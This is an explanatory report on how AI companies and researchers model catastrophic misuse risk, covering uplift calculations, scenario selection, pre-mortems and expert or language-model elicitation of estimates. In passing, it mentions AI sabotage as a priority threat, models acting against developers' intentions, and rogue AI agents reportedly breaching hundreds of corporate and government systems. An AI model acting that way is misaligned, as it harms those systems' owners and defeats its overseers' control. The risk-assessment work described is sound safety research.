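# Risk modelling and threat scenarios for catastrophic AI misuse: methods, evidence and effect on safety decisions

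## What is a risk model of AI misuse, and what is it meant to do?

A risk model of AI misuse is a structured estimate of how someone could use an AI system to cause serious harm, how often that might happen and how much damage would follow. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers build such models mainly for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where they fear that a capable system could supply skill or labour that attackers now lack. The models are meant to help a company decide whether to release a system, which requests the system should refuse, how well to guard it against theft, and when these protections are enough. The field is young and borrows most of its methods from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

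*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. A criminal group with moderate resources extorts money from small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious program and compose messages convincing enough to fool staff. Each attack then takes less time and expertise, so the group attacks more firms and succeeds more often, and the firms lose more money. This harm is far from catastrophic, but the reasoning has the same structure for a pandemic or a failed power grid, and extortion has the advantage that it happens all the time and leaves records.

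### A story, a chain and a model

People use the word "scenario" for several different things. One is a plain story. The US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) quotes an example in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material over central Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the southwest. An insurer can use this to estimate its losses on the buildings and workers it covers. But the story begins with the explosion and leaves out how the attackers obtained the material, who might have stopped them and how likely the attack is, so it is of little use to someone deciding where to intervene.

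A causal chain starts earlier and goes step by step. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say a well-formed chain should name the hazard that starts it, the conditions it needs, the events in order, the points where a defence could hold or fail, and the final harm. The extortion case might have these steps: the group picks a firm, a message gets past the mail filter, an employee opens it, the program evades the security software, the backups turn out to be useless, and the firm pays. Listing the steps shows, as the story did not, that AI may help a great deal with the message and do nothing about the backups.

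A quantified model gives an estimate for each step in the chain, with a range for the uncertainty, and combines the estimates into an amount of harm per year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want to be able to claim, for example, that if a system scores above a certain mark on a certain test, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. Touzet and colleagues, who also work mostly at the organisation SaferAI, argue that a model needs numbers so that people can weigh one risk against another or against the cost of a safeguard, and that it needs the chain because analysts otherwise tend to quantify whatever they have measurements for.

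The term "threat modelling" adds to the confusion. In computer security, it means listing the threats to a system one wants to protect. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in writing about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), it sometimes means listing the threats that the AI system poses to everyone else.

### Risk, baseline, uplift

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. For misuse they split the frequency in two, because AI can draw in new attackers and can also let existing ones work faster:

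risk per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

Baseline risk is the risk when attackers have no useful help from AI, and uplift is the risk that AI adds. Some made-up figures for the extortion case show how the factors affect the risk.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 |
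| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $2.0 million | $8.6 million |

No factor more than doubles, but the increases multiply, so the yearly loss rises more than fourfold. An evaluator who looked only at whether AI improves an attacker's odds would have predicted a rise to $3 million. This is why *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (better odds of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims). The paper applies the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyber attack, and in its nine models no single factor accounted for most of the increase.

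The product of these factors is an average, and *CENTRY* (2026) likewise defines AI risk as the expected harm over a specified period. For catastrophes, an average can mislead. An expected loss of $2 million a year could mean forty small extortions every year or a single $2 billion disaster once in a thousand years. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition, which Touzet and colleagues cite, keeps the parts separate: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Keeping them separate seems safer where the worst case matters most. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme losses dominate, and they would model those losses separately.

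*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look low-risk or high-risk depending on how one defines the event. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to harm. Any single conversation is then almost certainly safe, but over a year with a billion conversations, the chance that at least one leads to harm is about 63%, if the conversations are independent.

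Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's system adds to what other available systems already pose. Suppose the developer in the extortion case withholds its system, the criminals switch to rival products, and losses still reach $8.0 million. The same case gives an uplift from AI of $6.6 million a year but a marginal risk from this developer's system of only $0.6 million.

The literature uses the term "marginal risk" for both. Murray and colleagues use it to mean uplift, everything that AI adds to the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also compares an AI model with standard tools such as internet search. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI company's published safety framework, instead uses the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose as its point of comparison. From here on, this report uses "marginal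 risk" only in this last sense.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that if each new model has only to be not much worse than the poorly guarded ones already in circulation, progressively more dangerous models will pass. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this concern. The company undertakes to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is small. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, accordingly describes the company's periodic Risk Reports as assessing both overall and marginal risk.

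### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Most company frameworks follow an if-then rule. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, called a capability threshold, tests each new system for it, and applies stronger safeguards once a system seems to have it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For systems with this ability, Anthropic plans filters for dangerous content, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, continual attempts to break its own defences, and security measures.

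A good reason for working this way is that abilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate. A risk threshold would directly limit the likelihood and size of the harm. For instance, it might state that the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage with the system must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this kind of limit as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Applying capability thresholds still takes judgement, and in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its own, for automated AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

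Murray and colleagues argue in their cyber study that a company that has not measured risk cannot know how much a safeguard reduces it, and so cannot justify claiming that the safeguard is sufficient. For example, if a filter blocks nine out of ten dangerous requests and each try is independent, an attacker who can try seven times will get through more often than not. Whether that matters depends on how many people try, how quickly the company notices and bans them, and how much difficult work remains between getting an answer and harming someone. A test of the system's abilities measures none of these. Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model, but companies have tended to treat it as the output. Abilities also combine, so two that look tolerable separately may together make harm possible.

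The same gap appears when a company delays releasing a system. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. When to end such a pause depends on how much risk remains, which test scores alone do not establish.

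Numerical forecasts can also be publicly shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, something in the model needs revising, whereas a forecast of "significant" harm is compatible with almost any record. This argument for using numbers is strong for ransomware but much weaker for an engineered pandemic, because decades without an attack would be compatible with many different estimates.

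### The worry about false authority

The argument against numerical risk estimates is that people can give them more weight than the evidence behind them justifies. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate a budget. Advocates of modelling accept much of this criticism. Touzet and colleagues caution against the tendency to give numbers disproportionate weight even when their accuracy is doubtful.

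Carpenter and colleagues argue that assigning probabilities requires a list of the things that could happen, and for frontier AI some of the worst may be ones nobody has yet imagined. The total risk calculated from such a list doesn't show whether the list is complete. They propose continuing to write new scenarios and having separate people estimate the likelihood and harm of each. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), methods from the insurance industry suit harms that can be priced but can miss those that arise from several risks interacting. Koessler and colleagues observe that a fixed risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

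These objections seriously weaken the final total but do less damage to the chain of steps behind it, which can help locate weak points even for readers who distrust the numbers. The researchers who built the nine cyber models take roughly this position. They published their estimates so that other experts could say exactly where they disagree, and they advised against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. That advice is candid, but it leaves a gap, because a regulator or company would need the total to compare with a limit.

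Using words instead of numbers does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the dangers of models acting against their developers' intentions as "low", "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in its headline claims. Two readers can agree that something is "somewhat unlikely" while one has 20% in mind and the other 45%, without noticing that they disagree.

### Grounded and actionable

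Two tests help to judge these exercises. An estimate or plan is *grounded* if its main assumptions rest on evidence that an outsider can check. It is *actionable* if someone can learn from it what to do, when to do it and how to tell whether it was done.

The baseline estimates of Murray and colleagues pass the first test, because an informed outsider could catch a mistake in them. They rest on historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To check whether this review worked, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one cybersecurity expert was to assess, along with the written reasons for them. He objected to all three. The trial was small, with only one reviewer, and it covered familiar kinds of crime committed without AI, for which the evidence is strongest.

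In its policy, Anthropic calls a Risk Report "significantly redacted" when a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Such a report fails to show outside readers the grounds for its conclusions, even if those conclusions are sound. The policy's remedy is an external reviewer who sees nearly the whole text. Anthropic requires this review of a significantly redacted report only if the report also covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, although the trust that helps oversee the company can request a review in other cases. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a fully evidenced account of how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so the gravest scenarios are likely to be the hardest to support with public evidence.

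One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is actionable. In February 2026, the company set out to develop an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it would judge the result by a report comparing the two sets of findings. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. The goal was clear, but the claim of success is less well grounded because Anthropic assessed its own work.

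The policy's central recommendation for the industry fails the same test. For the weapons threshold described above, a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the system or stealing it. The policy lists measures this will probably require, but does not specify how strong the argument must be or what increase would count as significant. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and says third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, two developers could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the standard.

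## How are threat scenarios written and chosen?

No team can analyse every possible attack, so each developer first chooses a few to write up as scenarios. Two developers' risk assessments can therefore differ before either has estimated any risk. An attack left out at this stage gets no estimate later, and probably no test or safeguard of its own.

### Working forward and working backward

An event tree is one of two standard ways engineers lay out a path to harm. It starts with a hazard and follows what could happen next. In an invented example, criminals send one malicious message to each of 1,000 firms. Mail filters stop 900. Of the 100 messages that arrive, staff ignore 80 and open 20. Security software catches 15 of those, which leaves five firms with locked files. Three recover from backups, and the other two lose their files for good. The tree has five endings, only one of them a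 disaster, and an analyst can see how much each defence contributes. If AI-written messages got past the filters twice as often and nothing else changed, four firms would lose their files instead of two.

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back through its causes, which the analyst joins with "and" or "or". For example, a firm loses its files for good if attackers lock them *and* the backups fail. Attackers can lock the files if they get in through a malicious message, a stolen password *or* an unpatched server. The backups fail if nobody made any *or* if the attackers lock them too. The event tree, which began with a malicious message, omits the other two ways in. The fault tree omits everything else the attackers could do once inside, such as selling customer data. Event trees therefore help find the consequences of a known hazard and fault trees help find the causes of a known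 disaster, but neither helps much when both the hazard and the disaster are unknown.

Both methods suit machinery better than attackers, because an attacker who finds one route closed may try another. Computer security specialists therefore put the attacker's goal at the top of the tree and call the result an attack tree. Murray and colleagues considered attack trees for their cyber study but decided against them, because an attack tree describes one particular network and no single network can represent all small firms. Data at that level of detail are also sparse, and experts would have had to supply an unmanageable number of estimates, including how each step depends on the others.

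They instead built their scenarios from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 aims, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network. An aim becomes a step in a scenario only if failing at it would ruin the attack. This keeps the scenarios short but makes them somewhat less realistic, because each step either succeeds or fails and the attacker must succeed at all of them, while real attackers often get by with partial success.

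### SaferAI's nine cyber attacks

The same study describes its choice of scenarios in enough detail for others to try repeating it. The researchers describe each attack by its actor, target and vector (the sequence of events by which the actor does harm). They left out the attacker's intent and the strength of the defences because they could infer both from the other three.

The researchers classified actors on a five-level scale that runs from hobby hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They took targets from the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure and sorted the sectors into four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, organisations that interest spies, facilities that depend on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services. They first based the attack vectors on seven attack types from a study of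 real incidents, but these were too narrow. Phishing, for instance, is only one step in an attack, so the researchers worked out fuller sequences with cybersecurity experts.

Five actors, four targets and even the original seven attack types would give 140 combinations. To reduce the number, the researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably, and dropped near-duplicates. Four experts helped revise the list several times, and nine scenarios remained.

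| Actor level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisations with money or data | Deceptive messages, including fraud by business email |
| 2 | Organisations with money or data | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords |
| 2 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and password-stealing software, to gain access and sell it |
| 3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
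| 3 | Small firms | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| 4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage of control systems |
| 4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage of control systems |
| 5 | Organisations that interest spies | Espionage with malware that keeps changing form |

The realism filter seems the most questionable of the four because it could exclude attacks that AI makes possible, which may be the ones most worth modelling. The paper's example of an unrealistic scenario is a hobby hacker attacking critical infrastructure, which hobby hackers generally cannot do without capable AI. The two pairs in the table partly fill this gap by comparing the same attacker against a small and a large target, but they don't show what happens when a less skilled attacker goes after the same target.

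Filtering by expected uplift also limits what can be concluded from the results. In the models, current AI raises the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the researchers had already excluded attacks where they expected no help from AI, so this proportion doesn't show how often AI helps attackers in general. The final nine also include no attacks on transport and emergency services, one of the four target groups. Readers could not spot such a gap in a list that a few experts drew up from memory, but they can here because the researchers published their categories.

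### Starting from the outcome

AI companies typically begin threat modelling with the most severe outcomes, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers. To identify these outcomes, a company might study past disasters such as the Morris Worm of 1988, an early program that spread itself across the internet, or NotPetya, malware that crippled companies around the world in 2017.

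Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* listed catastrophic outcomes and then developed threat scenarios for each. The company called this approach "outcomes-led" in a passage that the technology site Wccftech quoted, and said it ran the scenario exercises internally and, where necessary, with outside experts. In April 2026 it announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as significantly updated and more rigorous. The new framework covers chemical and biological harm, cybersecurity and loss of control. It still starts with specific outcomes and then identifies the scenarios that might enable them.

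This method follows the logic of a fault tree and has the same strength, which is that every scenario leads to a harm someone has already judged worth preventing. Its weakness is that the scenarios depend on the initial list of outcomes, and experts who meet to work out how a given catastrophe could happen are unlikely to question whether it was the right one to consider.

Anthropic lists its criteria for choosing threats in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report. It prioritises threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and those where AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies and existing conditions. It gives less weight to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern. SaferAI's realism filter has no such exception, and would be better with one. Anthropic also considers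 whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and whether a threat would come with little warning, which makes prevention more important.

With these criteria Anthropic arrived at four priority threats. Two concern misuse, one through known chemical or biological weapons and the other through novel ones. The remaining two are sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Cyber attack by criminals or states is not among them, although it is one of Meta's three areas. This may be partly because Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as existential threats, and few cyber attacks would qualify. But the criteria also have no weights or cut-offs. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and at other times reasons informally, so two people could apply the criteria honestly and pick different threats.

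### A pre-mortem and its predictions

In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that a disaster has already happened and work out what could have led to it. Harvard's Belfer Center published one on 15 October 2026, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026). It traces how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper outlines two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine predictions described as falsifiable.

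In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, figures that also appear in some AI laws. This is a good start because a death toll is fairly easy to check. Deciding whether an attack is "AI-enabled" is harder, because someone who asked a chatbot two questions while planning a bombing used AI but may have gained nothing from it.

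Some of the expectations Casper described are much easier to test than others. The easiest to test concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He said that these stay about six months behind the best closed models, whose developers control all access. He therefore thought an open model might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Testers could check this at that time by giving the same tasks to both kinds of model. But the forecast is only about abilities, so the results would provide little evidence about whether an attack would follow.

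Casper also expects the first very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This prediction would be wrong only if terrorists used a well-safeguarded closed model, and many people would then take the attack itself as proof that the safeguards were poor. Naming the well-safeguarded models in advance would prevent this. Even then, there might be no evidence of which model was used, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer.

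Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, but this can be tested only if the event is defined broadly. Under the numerical threshold alone, an AI-assisted bombing that killed 60 people would count and would prove him wrong. But the paper's predictions are about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack, which excludes a bombing. Casper also says that "something's eventually going to happen", but he gives no date, so no number of years without an attack could refute the claim.

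There can also be only one first attack, and nine correct predictions about a single event would be much weaker evidence for the method than nine about separate events. Casper hopes the paper helps prevent the attack, in which case nobody will be able to score most of the predictions. The exercise can still be useful because it directs attention to choices that developers and governments are making now, which readers can criticise whether or not the two scenarios are likely.

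### Detail makes a story convincing and less likely

Adding detail to a threat scenario can make it seem more likely, although it can never raise its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman named Linda to 142 students as outspoken, bright and concerned with discrimination, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

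Professionals made the same mistake at a forecasting conference in 1982. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the combined scenario easier to believe even though it required more to happen.

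Threat scenarios are full of specific details. Adevărul's *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea*, a Romanian newspaper's summary of an article in The Telegraph, recounts an exercise by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, in which a fictional group uses AI to develop a pathogen. The group has a name and a front company with all its permits in order. The outbreak spreads through 13 countries, reaches 54,712 cases and 821 deaths, and eventually kills 60 million people. The researchers judged the scenario highly plausible. Such details give officials something definite to respond to in an exercise, but each one makes the exact story less probable. If a story has ten details and each has an 80% chance of being right given those before it, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

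In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise the use of fictional scenarios to predict how AI will affect security. They say people often stop thinking in probabilities, which they also handle badly. This criticism seems right. An improbable story can still help an analyst find a weak point, but people make a mistake when they treat its vividness as evidence that it is likely.

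One of several ways to reduce the error is to ask about numbers of cases instead of percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did so, because the wording helped people see that the second group is part of the first.

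Another approach is to leave out detail that nobody can support. Murray and colleagues break a step into specific techniques only when this would help experts estimate it. They keep steps such as "initial access" general for states and other highly capable attackers, whose methods vary widely and are often unknown. The resulting scenario is less vivid but covers many possible attacks.

Estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying the results also helps, since adding a step can then never raise the total. But this can understate the risk, because the product is the probability of only one route and many others may lead to the same disaster. A sceptic can make almost any catastrophe look negligible by dividing one route into enough steps and ignoring the other routes, so the analyst has to go back to the fault tree and add up the alternatives.

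### No list can prove itself complete

Adding up the alternatives requires knowing what they are, and people are poor at noticing what is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a tree without three of its main branches. They should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they assigned only 14% on average.

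Carpenter and colleagues attribute part of the gap in lists of AI catastrophes to the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones, which they call the Lucretius problem. Historical filters such as SaferAI's and Anthropic's strengthen this tendency. They are still reasonable, because without them a list fills up with attacks that nobody has a reason to attempt, but they are most likely to miss catastrophes that have no precedent.

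A list of scenarios can also miss misuse that is already happening. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said that it had used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve its security. Their accounts show that the group used AI for ordinary violence rather than the chemical, biological and cyber attacks that dominate company frameworks, though they cannot show how much worse it would have done without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

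An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) concludes that AI companies should give conventional threats about the same importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism specialists to do so. The strength of this argument depends on the threshold for a catastrophe. Ordinary bombs have often killed more than 50 people, so a company that adopts the Belfer threshold has no good reason to leave them out. The argument is weaker for a framework limited to the very worst harms. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) justifies special measures for a few risks partly by arguing that their effects could be immediate or irreversible, and most conventional attacks do not threaten society on that scale.

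Readers of a published grid like SaferAI's can spot some omissions, such as the missing transport scenarios, but the grid won't show them that a whole category is absent. SaferAI set out to model misuse, so every actor on its scale is human. No level on that scale describes the rogue AI agents from four companies that, according to Harvard Gazette, breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. Comparing each new incident with the list would expose such gaps, but only after the harm had occurred, which is tolerable for extortion but much less so for a pandemic.

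Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", the continual writing of scenarios to anticipate events. Insurance underwriters would supply the estimates, so the people who find a story compelling would not be the ones who rate it. The process should also produce a more varied list than a single expert meeting would. However, it gives no way to tell when to stop, because a round that turns up nothing new may mean that the list is complete or that the writers have run out of ideas.

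## Who supplies the estimates, and how good are they?

Police reports and insurance claims show roughly how often ransomware gangs succeed without AI. No such records exist for an unreleased AI system, so risk modellers have to ask for estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whom to ask. They considered experts in the relevant field, forecasters with a strong general record, and language models playing the part of experts. All three have supplied estimates of AI misuse, and a few of those estimates can be checked for accuracy.

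### The IDEA protocol

People in a meeting tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, reduces this problem. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. SaferAI uses a version called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate).

1. Each expert studies the same background material and answers alone. Every answer has four parts: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. For example, an expert might put an attacker's chance of success at 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%, and be 70% confident in that range.
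2. The experts compare their answers and reasons. They do not have to agree. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, the discussion is there to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence.
3. Each expert answers again, alone.
4. The organisers combine the second set of answers mathematically.

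The way they combine the experts' answers can greatly affect the result. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run medical trials, describes two options. The simpler one averages the experts' low, best and high values. If one expert gives a range of 5% to 15% and another gives 40% to 60%, the averaged range is 22.5% to 37.5%, which contains no value that either expert found plausible. The other option, which Murray and colleagues use, turns each expert's answer into a probability distribution and pools the distributions, so the disagreement stays visible.

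IDEA has a fairly good record on questions whose answers later become known. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that it did well against prediction markets in early studies, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop the protocol, says it accurately predicted which scientific findings would hold up when repeated. This record is a reason to prefer IDEA to asking experts informally, but it is weaker evidence about attacks with future AI systems, where experts have had far less chance to learn from their mistakes.

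### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

Pooling usually gives every expert equal weight, although some are better at estimating than others. The statistician Roger Cooke's "classical method" is meant to identify the better ones. The organisers include questions whose answers they know but the experts do not. For each of these, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

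Over 20 such questions, the truth should fall below a good estimator's low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values another nine times, and above the high value about once. A calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit this pattern. Someone could do well on calibration by giving enormously wide ranges, so an information score rewards narrow ones. The weight comes from multiplying the two:

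weight of an expert ∝ calibration score × information score

Calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, whereas information scores are usually much closer together. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.01 and 2, the products are 0.5 and 0.02, so the first expert gets 96% of the weight. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) lists as a drawback that the method often leaves only a few experts, and in many cases just one, with any influence. It adds that the extra questions are hard to choose and make more work for everyone.

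Questions for weighting experts would be especially hard to choose for AI misuse. Questions about last year's ransomware have known answers, but they test knowledge of current crime, and an expert could answer them all well without knowing how much a better AI system would change it. Questions about recent AI test results would be better, though they would favour people who follow AI closely and may know little about crime. Murray and colleagues gave their experts some practice in estimating probabilities but weighted them equally, which seems reasonable until someone finds suitable questions.

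### Nine experts and one kind of ransomware

For their cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms, which had ten factors to estimate, such as the number of attackers, the chance of getting into a network and the size of the ransom. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then review them after the discussion.

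The researchers described each level of AI ability by a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They used Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which draws on real software flaws. A typical question was how likely a criminal group is to write working malware if a given task is the hardest its AI system can reliably solve. This is hard to answer even for someone who knows both AI and crime well, because they have to infer from one solved task what else the system can do and how criminals would use it.

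The researchers could not check the answers against the truth, so they checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. At the lower end, an expert was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing.

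That could be a sign of overconfidence, but the measure can also give a low score to an expert who is right. Someone who knows something the others don't should be confident and far from the average. The researchers also acknowledge that the whole group could be wrong.

Some individual answers are more worrying. The researchers supplied a figure for one factor in attacks without AI, and one expert, apparently overlooking it, gave an estimate for attacks with AI that was three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. Some lapses are to be expected when experts answer 50 questions twice, but with only nine experts, each lapse affects the result. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit.

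A different panel might have given quite different numbers. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of human experts answered the same question about a criminal group's chance of developing malware. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculated in *Scalable Delphi* that the panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The starting figure without AI was only 25%, so the difference between panels was about as large as many of the effects the study was meant to measure.

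### Language models in place of experts

A panel like this takes each expert up to a month of part-time work per scenario. For the other eight scenarios, which supply most of the figures in the cyber study, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate the risk from AI by simulating experts. They gave it descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, asked it to answer as each of them, and had one human expert look for implausible results.

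The researchers compared the simulated panel with the human one on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Multiplying the estimates can easily produce a gap of that size. If the simulated experts put both the number of attackers and the number of attempts 70% lower than the humans did, their overall estimate would be 9% of the human figure (0.3 × 0.3), even if the two panels agreed on everything else. Close agreement on most of the questions therefore doesn't mean the overall estimates will be close. It also isn't clear which panel was more accurate.

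Sometimes the simulated experts predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less. The instructions ruled this out, because a system that could solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. The researchers suggest that the model simulating the experts may have been reacting to how relevant each task seemed, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's exercises with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also had the models predict an AI agent's score on a security benchmark from other agents' scores, a task with known answers. The predictions were good, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 and typical errors of about five percentage points. But the models' stated ranges were too narrow, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a test score from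 other test scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

The five personas add little variety. In the ransomware exercise, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, and by only 0.5 after each persona received a summary of the others' responses. Estimates from the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after the summary. Five personas on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

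The most useful result came from a mistake in the simulated panels' ransom estimates. Both panels estimated ransoms below the figure for attacks without AI, which made little sense. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. The background sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of ability.

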